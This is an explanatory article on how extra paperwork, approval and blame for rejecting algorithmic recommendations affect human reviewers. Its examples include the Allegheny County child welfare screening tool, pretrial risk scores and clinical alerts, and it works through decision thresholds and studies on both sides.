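# One-sided burdens on overriding algorithmic recommendations

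## What an override burden is

An override burden is the extra work, delay or scrutiny that a person faces for rejecting an algorithm's recommendation. Hospitals, courts and public agencies use software that proposes an action, such as investigating a family or withholding a drug, and leave the formal decision to a person. Often, accepting the recommendation requires nothing further, while rejecting it may mean writing a rationale, finding a supervisor or waiting for someone else to sign.

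The child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, is a well-documented example. When someone reports possible child neglect, a call screener records the details and looks up county records on the people involved. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the screener then clicks once to run the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model in use since 2016. It produces a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a court will remove the child from home within two years. The screener recommends whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending an investigator, and a supervisor decides.

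Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed 13 of the hotline's staff for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. They describe a case in which the score seemed high mainly because the calculation wrongly included the child's father, who the screener knew was in jail and had no contact with the child. Nothing else pointed to immediate danger, and the staff overrode the tool.

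If a referral like that one scores 18 or more and the household includes a child under 16, the display shows "High Risk Protocol" instead of a number, and the software preselects "screen in". A supervisor who agrees leaves the selection alone and the referral goes to an investigator, but one who disagrees has to change the selection and type a justification. The county records and reviews the override, and an analytics team discusses the number of overrides at monthly meetings.

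Agreeing with a recommendation to investigate burdens other people. An investigator has to visit the home and finish within 60 days, and the family has to live through the investigation. One supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues that caseworkers had complained about referrals the supervisor screened in under organizational pressure. The person making the decision bears little of this, and an override burden includes only what that person bears.

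### Terms

A *recommendation* is the action an algorithm proposes. Some software states it explicitly, as the high-risk notice does, and other software implies it with a score above or below a cut-off. The *reviewer* is the person with formal authority to accept or reject the recommendation. In Allegheny, this is the supervisor. An *override* is any decision that differs from the recommendation, whether the reason is good or bad. A *corrective override* replaces a wrong recommendation with a better decision.

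A *default* is the decision that the software pre-selects or that takes effect if the reviewer does nothing. An override burden is *one-sided* when accepting the recommendation carries no comparable requirement. If Allegheny's supervisors had to write a paragraph on every referral, whichever way they decided, the burden would not be one-sided.

The *override rate* is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations, and it means little without a unit and a period. For Allegheny's high-risk flag, the county's figures imply that supervisors overrode 39 percent of flagged referrals between December 2016 and November 2018. A later research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites an earlier finding of about a quarter, without giving a period. Other figures for the same flag count children instead of referrals, and one referral can cover several children.

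### Who pays, and when

The lightest burden is a pre-selected default. Overriding it takes some attention and a click or two at the moment of decision. Since doing nothing counts as agreement, it is hard to tell from the record whether a supervisor studied the file and agreed or barely looked at it.

A required reason is an explanation the reviewer must give to complete the override. It comes in two forms, and the first is a menu. The help page for the *Policy Override (family assessment) screen* in SACWIS, Ohio's child welfare software, describes a yes-or-no question about applying an override to a family's risk level. Answering "yes" opens a list of reasons to tick. A worker can do this in seconds and the agency can count the answers, but a worker whose real reason is missing from the list will probably tick the nearest one. Ohio also asks for a written narrative.

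The other form is free text, which takes minutes because the reviewer has to compose an argument while other calls are waiting. Kawakami and colleagues explain that the designers of the Allegheny tool meant the text box to create friction and prompt reflection, and partly to collect feedback on scores that looked wrong. Staff found it tedious, and one supervisor who seldom heard back thought the "narratives" were a waste of time. A written reason can also matter to its writer much later. If a child comes to harm after a supervisor has overridden the tool to screen out a referral, the file contains that supervisor's argument for not investigating, whereas a supervisor who went along with the tool has written no such argument.

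When an override needs a second person's approval, the person requesting it has to make the case, and the approver has to read the case and take on part of the responsibility. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) describes the Allegheny rule as requiring a supervisor's approval when a call worker wants to screen out a referral scoring 18 or more. In the process that Kawakami and colleagues observed, however, supervisors made the final decision on ordinary referrals too, so the rule probably adds an explicit act and some writing by someone already involved, rather than a new person. In a hospital, the approval can be an extra step. Ordering software may raise a *soft stop*, an alert that the prescriber can dismiss, or a *hard stop*, which blocks the order until someone else approves it or the prescriber changes it.

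Escalation sends the case to someone else, and the burden is mostly delay. The case stays open for the reviewer, and the patient or defendant, who had no say in the override, also has to wait.

Timing can also be one-sided after the decision. The UK Home Office uses a tool named IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) to recommend immigration decisions and enforcement action. According to *Automating the hostile environment*, by the campaign group Privacy International, officials have to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and they have longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance.

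The last kind of burden is later scrutiny of how often each person or team overrides. It comes weeks afterwards and concerns the total, so a reviewer may feel it most on the override that seems likely to push the month's count too high. Allegheny's staff did not know whether the analytics team had an acceptable number in mind, but in some months they felt they had crossed a line. Some told Kawakami and colleagues that they sometimes agreed with the tool against their own best judgment. The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting IPIC's recommendations. This addresses only part of the concern, because Allegheny's staff knew of no target either, and the counting still made them careful.

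Agencies tend to combine these burdens. Allegheny applies a default, a free-text reason and later scrutiny to the same decision, so even if supervisors there clearly changed their behaviour, researchers could not tell which burden caused the change.

### Disagreement or outcome

Requiring a reviewer to explain any departure from a recommendation is different from requiring a reviewer to explain a certain outcome, whatever the recommendation was. For example, suppose a judge deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial has a risk score that implies either release or detention. One court might require reasons for every departure from the score, while another might require reasons for every detention, even when the score implied detention.

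| Score implies | Judge decides | Court that asks about departures | Court that asks about detentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | No reason needed | No reason needed |
| Release | Detain | Reason needed | Reason needed |
| Detain | Release | Reason needed | No reason needed |
| Detain | Detain | No reason needed | Reason needed |

The rules have the same effect when a judge detains someone whom the score favoured releasing, which may be why people confuse them. They differ when the score favours detention. In the court that asks judges to explain departures from the score, a judge must then write an explanation to release someone but not to detain them, so the rule favours following the algorithm. In the court that asks judges to explain detentions, agreeing with the score takes more effort than overriding it.

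If detentions fall after a court starts requiring reasons for each one, that is evidence that judges choose an outcome less often when it takes more work. It is weak evidence about whether requiring reasons makes judges defer to a score.

A burden can also depend on both disagreement with the recommendation and the outcome chosen, so that it differs with the direction of the override. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes an example from Allegheny County. A supervisor must explicitly approve screening out a referral that the tool flags as high risk. The tool recommends screening out referrals it flags as low risk, but screening one in doesn't require that approval. Referrals with scores in the middle have no default.

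The county set its high-risk threshold to catch as many as possible of the children in danger of fatal or near-fatal injury. An agency that worries more about missing a danger than about making a needless visit will want closing a file to be harder than opening one. If the burden has any effect, the hotline investigates some families whom its supervisors would otherwise have left alone. Ohio's form does the opposite and requires writing for the more cautious decision, since its override raises a family to the "intensive" risk level.

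### Why a low override rate proves little

A low override rate does not show that an algorithm is good, even when experienced staff can correct its mistakes. The invented figures below illustrate this. Each agency handles 1,000 recommendations a year, and each case has one right answer and one wrong one.

| Agency | Wrong recommendations | Effort of overriding | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Override rate | Wrong decisions in the end |
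|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | Low | 40 | 10 | 5% | 20 |
| B | 200 | High | 45 | 5 | 5% | 160 |
| C | 50 | Low | 40 | 160 | 20% | 170 |

Agencies A and B have the same override rate. A's algorithm is good, and its staff catch most of the mistakes. B's algorithm is wrong four times as often, but overriding it is so burdensome that the staff leave 155 of its 200 mistakes uncorrected. A high override rate is not reassuring either. Agency C uses the same algorithm as A, but its staff often override it on weak grounds and end up with more wrong decisions than B.

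Real agencies can rarely fill in the middle columns. When a supervisor screens out a referral, no investigator visits, so nobody learns what a visit would have found.

A trend in the override rate is no easier to interpret, because a falling rate could mean that staff have given up on improving the tool or that the tool has become more accurate. Allegheny's staff believed they disagreed with the tool less than they used to, and Kawakami and colleagues link this partly to staff no longer expecting their feedback to improve it. The county had also rebuilt the model in 2018, with better measured accuracy.

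### Three settings and three views

Most of the evidence on one-sided burdens comes from three kinds of workplace. At child welfare hotlines, staff decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. Allegheny's hotline received 15,768 referrals in 2017, and a typical referral takes 30 to 60 minutes of work.

A judge or magistrate decides whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial. Many American courts provide a risk score for that decision, and some require the judge to give reasons for departing from what the score implies.

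Hospital prescribing software warns clinicians about things like drug interactions, allergies and doses. Most of these alerts come from simple rules rather than learned models, but they are numerous, and hospitals have long asked clinicians to give a reason for dismissing one.

People disagree about what these burdens do. One view is that having to write a reason disciplines reviewers' judgment by making them stop and drop overrides based on habit or a hunch. Allegheny's designers had something like this in mind with their text box.

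Another view is that one-sided burdens produce *nominal review*, human review that formally takes place but rarely changes an outcome, even when the recommendation is wrong. Privacy International fears this is happening at the Home Office, where officials also face backlogs and casework targets. In its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, sent to the regulator in August 2025, it says "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny.

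Allegheny County also called its defaults and written justifications "nudges", but considered them too weak. It reported in 2019 that they had increased agreement with the model only minimally, and it was considering something stronger. This fits a third view, that one-sided burdens change the paperwork more than the decisions.

The middle columns of the table should look different under each view. If burdens discipline judgment, reviewers should mainly override fewer correct recommendations. If burdens make review nominal, reviewers should also stop correcting wrong ones, as they mostly have in agency B. If burdens only change the paperwork, the numbers of both kinds of override should stay about the same.

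## How a small cost of disagreeing changes a decision

Suppose a hotline supervisor thinks a recommendation to investigate is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The supervisor should override it if doing so takes no extra work, but if overriding takes ten minutes of typing, a slight doubt may not be enough. Simple algebra gives the amount of doubt the supervisor needs.

### A fixed cost

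Let p be the reviewer's probability that the recommendation is wrong. Let L be the loss from a wrong decision, assumed for now to be the same for either kind of mistake. Let k be the fixed burden of overriding, such as the effort of writing a justification, in the same units as L. There are only two possible decisions, so overriding is right whenever the recommendation is wrong.

A reviewer who accepts expects to lose pL. A reviewer who overrides expects to lose (1 − p)L, since the override may itself be the mistake, and also pays k for certain. Overriding is the better choice when

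(1 − p)L + k < pL

which rearranges to

p > 1/2 + k/(2L)

With L = 100 and k = 20, the threshold is 60 percent, so a supervisor who puts the chance of error at 55 percent will not override the recommendation.

An override made at probability p saves (2p − 1)L on average. At 55 percent that is 10, which is less than the 20 worth of effort it takes. If that effort is a real loss, the supervisor is right not to override. A fixed burden matters less as the stakes rise. If L is 1,000, the same k moves the threshold only to 0.51.

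The trouble is that reviewers pay all of k and usually feel only part of L, which falls mostly on other people. If the reviewer feels a share s of the loss, the threshold becomes

p > 1/2 + k/(2sL)

At s = 0.25 the threshold is 0.9. A reviewer who is 85 percent sure that the recommendation is wrong will now accept it, although overriding would save 70 on average and take effort worth 20. The threshold reaches 1 at s = 0.2, and at that share or below the reviewer never overrides, even when certain that the recommendation is wrong.

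Conscience and professional pride raise s, but even caring reviewers can have a low s if they never learn how their cases ended, because they then have little to feel a loss about.

### A cost of being wrong

The reviewer bears the burden k whether the override turns out to be right or wrong, whereas blame usually comes only after a bad outcome. Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess modeled this kind of blame in 2022.

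In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a person such as a judge chooses between a safe action (detaining a defendant) and a risky one (releasing the defendant), and an algorithm recommends one of the two. A mistake carries a loss of L, as before, but a mistake made against the recommendation carries an extra loss of Δ. The model allows different losses for wrongly choosing the safe action and wrongly choosing the risky one, while the table below uses the same L and Δ for both.

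| Judge's action | What the defendant would do if free | Loss if the algorithm recommended release | Loss if the algorithm recommended detention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Attend court, no new arrest | 0 | 0 |
| Release | Miss court or get arrested again | L | L + Δ |
| Detain | Attend court, no new arrest | L + Δ | L |
| Detain | Miss court or get arrested again | 0 | 0 |

Accepting still has an expected loss of pL. Overriding now has an expected loss of (1 − p)(L + Δ), so the judge overrides only when

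p > (L + Δ)/(2L + Δ)

If L and Δ are both 100, the threshold is 0.67.

McLaughlin and Spiess give institutional reasons for expecting a Δ. A bad outcome can set off an audit or a lawsuit, and a hiring manager can explain a poor hire more easily if the pre-employment test was favourable. They also derive Δ from prospect theory, a standard behavioural economics theory that people weigh losses from a reference point more heavily than gains. If the recommendation is the reference point and losses count twice as much as gains, Δ equals L, as in the example.

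Δ may also be much larger in one direction. If a judge releases someone against advice and that person commits a crime, the mistake is public, but nobody finds out if a detained person would have behaved well. A judge who mainly fears this kind of blame will hesitate to override a recommendation to detain but have little fear of overriding one to release.

Paperwork and blame can produce the same threshold. With L = 100, a paperwork burden of k = 20 and added blame of Δ = 50 both give 0.6. A reviewer who is certain that the recommendation is wrong expects no blame for overriding it, so even an enormous Δ leaves the threshold below 1, whereas a large enough k stops the override. With a fixed k, a larger L lowers the threshold. Blame probably grows with the harm, though, and if Δ doubles whenever L doubles, the threshold doesn't change. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) reports an experiment in which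 participants facing higher stakes tended to defer more to an AI when it was wrong. This was only a trend, but a fixed burden alone would lead to less deference at higher stakes.

Allegheny's required justification probably imposes both burdens, typing now and possible blame later. With L = 100, k = 20 and Δ = 100, the threshold is 0.73.

### Do people blame reviewers more for overriding?

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that people sometimes judge doctors more harshly for disagreeing with an AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed something on a scan. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56 percent of participants sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI. Half did when an AI had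 also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it.

The radiologist made the same mistake every time, so the gap between a half and three-quarters is a rough measure of Δ. It suggests an extra penalty about half as large as the blame for a mistake that the AI shared. If L is 100, that makes Δ 50, which has the same effect as a paperwork burden of 20. The conversion is crude because a verdict is only one of the things a radiologist worries about.

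The penalty for rejecting an AI's advice depends on what the AI recommended. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians about a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose. The AI had advised either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Americans rated accepting standard advice at 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness and rejecting it at 4.74. Both German groups also rated accepting standard advice as more reasonable than rejecting it. When the advice was nonstandard, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting it about equally.

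A doctor who rejects standard advice also gives nonstandard treatment, so some of the penalty could be for the treatment itself. The American ratings suggest that the treatment doesn't explain all of it. Giving the nonstandard dose scored 5.16 when the AI had recommended it and 4.74 when the AI had advised against it. German laypeople's ratings showed no clear difference in that comparison.

These are judgments by strangers, and blame matters here only if decision-makers anticipate it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) tested this on bail decisions in Kentucky. Before June 2011, judges could hear whether an algorithm rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. A new state law then recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate. The ratings worked as before, so the recommendation gave judges who already used them no new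 information about the defendant. To override it, a judge only had to say "flight risk" to an officer on the phone.

Albright estimates that the recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the cut-off, after allowing for judges who had previously ignored the ratings. This increase would be expected if recommendations protect judges whose decisions go wrong, as well as informing them. If recommendations only informed judges, bail decisions should have stayed the same.

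In Albright's model, a recommendation reduces the blame for mistakes made by following it, while in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, it adds blame for mistakes made by overriding it. Halving the blame in the first case or doubling it in the second moves the threshold to the same point, 0.67.

The Kentucky result is good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions even when overriding it takes almost no paperwork. It is weaker evidence that judges followed the recommendation because they feared blame. The recommendation came from the legislature, and some judges may have thought they ought to comply with a new law.

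Elections offer another clue because they temporarily make blame more damaging. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rates at which defendants missed court or reoffended changed little. Tennis is a looser parallel, since umpires have no recommendation to follow. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) found that after the Hawk-Eye camera system began correcting umpires in public, they called more close balls in, making fewer mistakes on balls that landed in and more on balls that landed out.

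### What the organisation loses

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as Δ grows, people follow recommendations more and the organisation's expected loss rises or stays the same. This is because reviewers often know things the algorithm doesn't, as Allegheny's staff did about the jailed father, and they waste that knowledge when they accept a recommendation to avoid trouble.

The loss is easy to calculate in one of the paper's examples, where each case has two random numbers between 0 and 1. The reviewer sees one and the algorithm uses the other. The risky action goes badly if the numbers add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends the safe action when its own number is above 0.5, and the reviewer sees the recommendation but not the algorithm's number. The reviewer or the algorithm deciding alone would be wrong a quarter of the time.

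The table applies this section's thresholds to 10,000 such cases, with L = 100. The reviewer faces the same burden for overriding in either direction.

| Cost of overriding | Threshold for p | Overrides | Corrective overrides | Wrong decisions in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 2,500 | 1,875 | 1,250 |
| k = 20 | 0.6 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 1,300 |
| Δ = 100 | 0.67 | 1,667 | 1,389 | 1,389 |
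| k = 20, s = 0.25 | 0.9 | 500 | 475 | 2,050 |
| k = 20, s = 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2,500 |

Without a burden, the reviewer and the algorithm together make half as many mistakes as either would alone. With the burden in the bottom row, they make as many mistakes as the algorithm would alone.

A burden on overriding raises the share of overrides that are corrective, from 75 percent with no burden to 95 percent when the threshold is 0.9. An agency that checked only its overrides would conclude that its staff's judgment was improving, even though its wrong decisions had risen from 1,250 to 2,050.

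Whether the burden is worthwhile depends heavily on s, the share of the loss that reviewers feel. When they feel the whole loss, paperwork with a k of 20 prevents 500 overrides and saves 10,000 in effort. The 50 additional wrong decisions cause 5,000 in harm, so the agency gains 5,000 overall. When reviewers feel a quarter of the loss, the same paperwork saves 40,000 in effort but causes 80,000 in harm. Blame is harder to justify this way because it causes 139 additional wrong decisions without saving any work.

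Real reviewers are unlikely to start from the top row. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 articles that compared people, algorithms and people assisted by algorithms. The assisted people did best in only 16. This later paper drops the fixed assumptions about how people respond to advice. In its experiment, participants made 25 simulated hiring decisions and did best with an algorithm built on the assumption that people take advice mainly when they are unsure. The paper also proposes withholding some recommendations, which leaves the reviewer nothing to override in those cases.

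A recommendation can even be worse than none. This happens when Δ is very large and the reviewer knows much more than the algorithm, because the reviewer then sets aside good information to follow poor advice.

### Sixty cases in a day

So far, the cost of an override has stayed within its own case. In a busy office it spreads to the others.

A hypothetical reviewer has 480 minutes for 60 cases, or 8 minutes a case. Each override takes another 12 minutes for the written reason and the approval. If nine recommendations deserve overriding and the reviewer overrides them all, that takes 108 minutes and leaves 372 for ordinary review, or 6.2 minutes a case.

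The reviewer now has less time to notice a tenth mistake. If a proper review takes at least 7 minutes, the reviewer has time for only five overrides a day. A colleague who accepts every recommendation still has the full 8 minutes for each case, or can finish early.

Overtime, a lighter caseload, or having someone else write the reasons would remove the problem. Without one of these, the real k is larger than the 12 minutes, because it also includes whatever the reviewer misses elsewhere. It also rises during the day, so k is higher for an override at four o'clock, with a dozen files left, than for the same override at nine.

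Laboratory studies suggest that people rely more on advice when they have less time. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), only 28 participants assessed pathology cases with AI advice. Under time pressure, a measure of how far they moved from their own first answer towards the AI's rose slightly, from 0.48 to 0.54. In *Algorithm Reliance*, an experiment on service work, participants were also more willing to use an algorithm's advice when customers arrived faster.

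Both results hold even when people don't have to fill in a form to disagree. A one-sided burden adds to the pressure to agree by taking time only from people who disagree. The task in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) had this kind of burden. Participants working against a time limit could follow the AI's label for a distorted image and move on, or open another screen and choose among 16 labels themselves.

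### What the formulas leave out

Some people like overriding because they may enjoy autonomy or want to show that they can do without the machine. If overriding brings a private benefit b, the threshold becomes 1/2 + (k − b)/(2sL), which can be below one-half. With b = 30, L = 100, s = 1 and no burden, the reviewer overrides whenever p is above 0.35, and so rejects many recommendations that are probably right. A burden of k = 20 raises the threshold to 0.45 and improves the decisions.

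There is evidence that b is sometimes large. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants knew the AI's recommendations were 85 percent accurate. They followed the AI 4.5 percentage points less often when made more concerned about their image. The answers they gave instead were right only about a quarter of the time.

*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) describes a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, where merchants overrode 71 percent of an algorithm's recommendations and reduced profitability by almost 6 percent. But their overrides raised profits on newer products, for which the algorithm had little sales history, so a burden on every override would have discouraged some good ones too.

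The formulas also keep p fixed while the reviewer writes, but putting an objection into words may show that it is weak or turn up a better reason. Then k leads to some extra thinking, which makes the comparison with an unburdened reviewer unfair. More thinking won't always help, though. In *Raising the Stakes*, participants who took longer were better at sticking to their own correct answers, but they also rejected more correct advice. Reviewers who accept a recommendation to get out of writing an objection also miss any benefit of writing one.

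Finally, p is the reviewer's own estimate and may be badly calibrated. With a threshold of 0.6, a reviewer who estimates 0.55 accepts the recommendation, even if recommendations in similar cases are wrong nine times out of ten, while an overconfident colleague who estimates 0.8 overrides one that is probably right. The burden therefore filters overrides by confidence, and works well only where reviewers are more accurate when they are more confident. Reviewers have trouble learning whether this is true of them if they see results after only one of the two decisions, as at a child welfare hotline.

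All three views of one-sided burdens are consistent with this arithmetic but assume different values for its terms. Someone who thinks burdens discipline judgment can argue that reviewers enjoy overriding or trust their hunches too much. Someone who thinks burdens make review nominal can argue that s is small and blame is large, so the threshold is close to 1. If k is tiny compared with sL, or reviewers rarely have doubts between one-half and the threshold, even a badly designed form will change very few decisions.

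## The case for making overrides harder than acceptance

Most supporters of one-sided burdens think reviewers should be free to reject a recommendation but should have to give a reason, because they believe the recommendation is usually the better guess. The idea also applies to scores that staff work out by hand. About two-thirds of American states use a version of Structured Decision Making, a child welfare risk assessment that caseworkers fill in themselves, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). Ohio's screen for overriding a scored assessment includes a list of reasons and a written narrative.

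*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) notes that Northpointe, the developer of the COMPAS risk score used in criminal justice, advised agencies to encourage staff to override a computed risk "as appropriate". An override form fits that advice only if it is easy enough to complete that staff still override when they should.

### The better guess on average

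Before launching its tool, Allegheny County commissioned an ethics review from Tim Dare, a philosopher, and Eileen Gambrill, a professor of social work. The review appears in *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017), by the county's Department of Human Services. The county called the reviewers independent, although both had belonged to the research consortium that won the contract.

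Dare and Gambrill argue that hotline staff will make mistakes in these decisions with or without a model, so the model should be compared with the alternatives rather than with perfection. They write that predictive models make fewer errors than hand-completed risk tools and "even very good child protection professionals". They see "significant ethical issues" in not using the most accurate measure, and the county agreed. If they are right, a supervisor who sets the prediction aside is probably making the decision worse, and it seems reasonable to ask the supervisor to explain why.

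The county had some evidence for the premise. A simple rule that flags any referral involving someone with two or more referrals in the past year would have selected 21 percent of referrals, and 15 percent of those led to a foster care placement within two years. Of the same number of referrals selected with the model, 27 percent led to a placement in that time. In California, researchers compared a similar model with Structured Decision Making, an assessment completed by hand. Of the children the model rated as very high risk, 74.9 percent entered foster care, against 50.3 percent of an equally large group chosen with the assessment.

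The hotline's earlier decisions also looked poor when researchers later scored them. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) reports that staff had screened out one in four of the children the model would have flagged. Staff had also investigated 48 percent of the lowest-risk cases, and only 1 percent of those investigations led to a placement.

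None of this shows that the model is right when a supervisor disagrees with it. Suppose a tool is right in 850 of 1,000 cases, and reviewers want to override it in 100. It could reach that 85 percent average by being right in 780 of the 900 undisputed cases and 70 of the disputed ones, and then the reviewers should usually give way. It could also reach it by being right in 820 of the undisputed cases and only 30 of the disputed ones, and then they would do better to override it every time.

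The Allegheny and California comparisons all concern average performance. They compare the model with a rule of thumb, a hand-completed assessment and the hotline's earlier practice, but not with a supervisor who has seen the score, read the file and still disagrees. There is some reason to think such supervisors have useful information. When a fault made the tool display wrong scores during its first year, the hotline's decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones.

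Supporters can reply that the supervisor still decides, and that one with a good reason to override only needs the time to write it down. The county made a similar point when it asked itself whether staff would be afraid to "defy the score". It said that supervisors had full discretion and that, in the tool's first full year, they had screened in just 63 percent of the referrals it flagged. The supporters' argument is good if the form is quick to fill out and supervisors feel enough of the harm from a wrong decision to take the trouble.

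### Consistency between reviewers

Another problem described in the 2017 documents is that staff used the same facts differently. One screener might send a child's referral for investigation because of the father's recent criminal record, while another ignored the same information about a different child. The county had no way to ensure that staff looked at the available records or gave them the same weight. Making the algorithm's recommendation the default and requiring a reason to override it gives staff a more consistent starting point.

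The best evidence for this premise comes from Rittenhouse and colleagues, who compared referrals in Allegheny before and after it adopted the tool. Among the riskiest referrals, those involving Black children had been about nine percentage points more likely to be screened in than those involving White children. The tool cut that gap by six points. Among 29 screeners who had handled enough calls in both periods, those with unusually large racial gaps also moved closer to the rest. Rittenhouse and colleagues credit the high-risk default with much of the improvement in equity.

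Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool and still work with the county. The effect of the override burden is again hard to separate from the effects of the score and the default. Effects were smaller for middling scores, which had no default, and this suggests that the default mattered. But the highest scores would also be the most likely to change someone's mind on their own.

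The researchers acknowledge that consistent decisions can still be inaccurate. A flaw in a model affects everyone's cases, while a supervisor's odd habits affect only that supervisor's. The researchers therefore also measured how often the hotline screened out a referral involving a child who then entered foster care within six months. After the tool was introduced, the rate of these mistakes fell by 22 percent for White children and 11 percent for Black children, with the decline coming from high-risk referrals.

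The downside is less clear. Among the same high-risk referrals, investigations that led to no foster care placement became more common but investigations that substantiated no allegation became less common, so whether the default produced more needless visits depends on what counts as needless. Rittenhouse and colleagues think the benefits outweigh any harm, because a missed case can leave a child in serious danger and a visit may bring a family help. That seems plausible for the tool as a whole, but it is weaker support for the form, since the default might have done as much without it.

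FREOPP, an American think tank that favours predictive tools, associates Allegheny's tool with a 23 percent reduction in child deaths and near-deaths. Even if the tool caused the entire reduction, the figure wouldn't show how much came from the score and how much from making overrides harder.

### Counting the same fact twice

A reviewer can also go wrong by using a fact that is already in the score. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) lists the inputs to the second version of the model, which include the children's ages, recent referrals, the months a parent spent in the county jail and the type of allegation. Suppose a supervisor screens out a flagged referral because the mother has stayed out of jail for two years. If that predicts lower risk, the model has already lowered the score for it, and the supervisor is counting it again. Having to write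 "mother out of jail since 2017" might expose the problem, at least to whoever reads it.

Whether a supervisor's reason for an override is new depends on what the model already uses. The first version did not use the allegation, so a supervisor who overrode it because the complaint was trivial was adding information. From late 2018 the model used the type of allegation, but still not the details of what the caller saw or how the caller knew.

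The objection is that staff could not tell whether a reason for overriding the score is new or already reflected in it. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledges research finding that screeners did not know which data went into the score or how much each item counted. Typing out a reason won't help them unless someone who knows the model replies.

Some of the staff's objections clearly raised information that the score had not already counted. In surveys during the tool's first months, staff worried that the score missed recent improvements, such as a family doing better because it was now receiving services, or relied on outdated records. A burden meant to discourage double counting also falls on a supervisor who has just learned that the file is out of date.

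### Second thoughts

The tool's designers hoped the text box would make supervisors reconsider, but the county's documents put more emphasis on steering decisions and keeping records.

Dare and Gambrill's review gives a reason to add friction only to overrides. They warn that people look for evidence that fits what they already believe and tend to see failing to act as less harmful than acting. Screening out a referral is a failure to act, so it may feel safer than it is. If supervisors are already biased toward screening out, a form that slows them down only when they screen out a high-risk referral corrects that bias, while a form for every decision would leave it in place.

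But the same review warns about the opposite error. Once a family is labeled high-risk, staff may treat the prediction as something that has already happened and interpret everything else accordingly. Dare and Gambrill call this one of the most obvious dangers of the label and recommend training to counter it. A supervisor who believes the flag too readily needs to pause as much as one who dismisses it, but a form that appears only when supervisors disagree with the flag won't make the first one pause.

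The county found that its nudges had raised agreement only minimally, which suggests that few supervisors changed their minds while typing. They may have reconsidered and stood by their decisions, but the override rate can't show that.

### What the record is for

A written reason for an override can help people other than its writer. If twenty supervisors override the tool because it counts a father who no longer lives with the family, an analyst who reads their explanations can fix the model. In 2024 the county also planned to tell screeners which kinds of override improve decisions and which weaken them, and it could not do this without a record.

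However, overrides are a skewed sample of the tool's faults. In the early surveys, nearly three-quarters of screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11 percent said they often did. When a supervisor noticed a strange score but accepted it, the override form recorded nothing. The county seems to have noticed this gap, because in 2018 it planned a separate function for reporting surprising scores, with the research team reviewing each report. That is a better way to find faults, and it doesn't require making disagreement harder.

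Making overrides hard can also distort the data when staff enter the scores themselves. UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold* describes research on child welfare risk assessments in which some workers in what the study calls a "tight state" manipulated the tool, while others escalated families whom clinical judgment probably would not have considered at risk. In either case, the agency's records would show few overrides. Allegheny is less exposed to manipulation because its staff cannot alter a score by hand.

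Supporters also say that a record of reasons lets people challenge a decision that departs from the standard. This works in Ohio, where an override raises a family's risk level and the narrative gives the family something specific to dispute. In Allegheny, the written reasons concern families the county decided not to investigate. A family under investigation after a high-risk flag would want to know why the supervisor accepted the recommendation, but the supervisor did not have to record a reason.

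### A ceiling on overrides

An agency that reviews its overrides could go further and set an expected maximum override rate. If a tool is wrong in 10 percent of cases and staff override it in 30 percent, then at least 20 percent of all cases are overrides of correct recommendations, even if staff catch every mistake. A manager can therefore tell, without reviewing individual cases, that at least two-thirds of the overrides are errors. A maximum would also stop staff from gradually returning, through repeated exceptions, to the unaided judgment that the tool replaced.

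The argument depends on a reliable error rate, which is hard to get, as the Allegheny case shows. Vaithianathan and colleagues report that, in tests of the model's second version, the share of referrals meeting the high-risk criteria that led to a placement within two years was 43 percent in one place and 47.6 percent in another. If a flag is right only when a placement follows, more than half of the flags were wrong. Supervisors overrode 39 percent of flagged referrals under the first version, and by that measure all of those overrides could in principle have been correct.

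Supporters would reasonably object that an investigation can help a family without ending in a placement. But then the placement figures don't measure the tool's error rate, and nobody knows where to set the ceiling.

Another weakness of a fixed ceiling is that it doesn't change when the tool gets worse. During the first-year fault, staff had good reason to override more often than usual, and a limit based on normal months would have discouraged them when their judgment was most useful.

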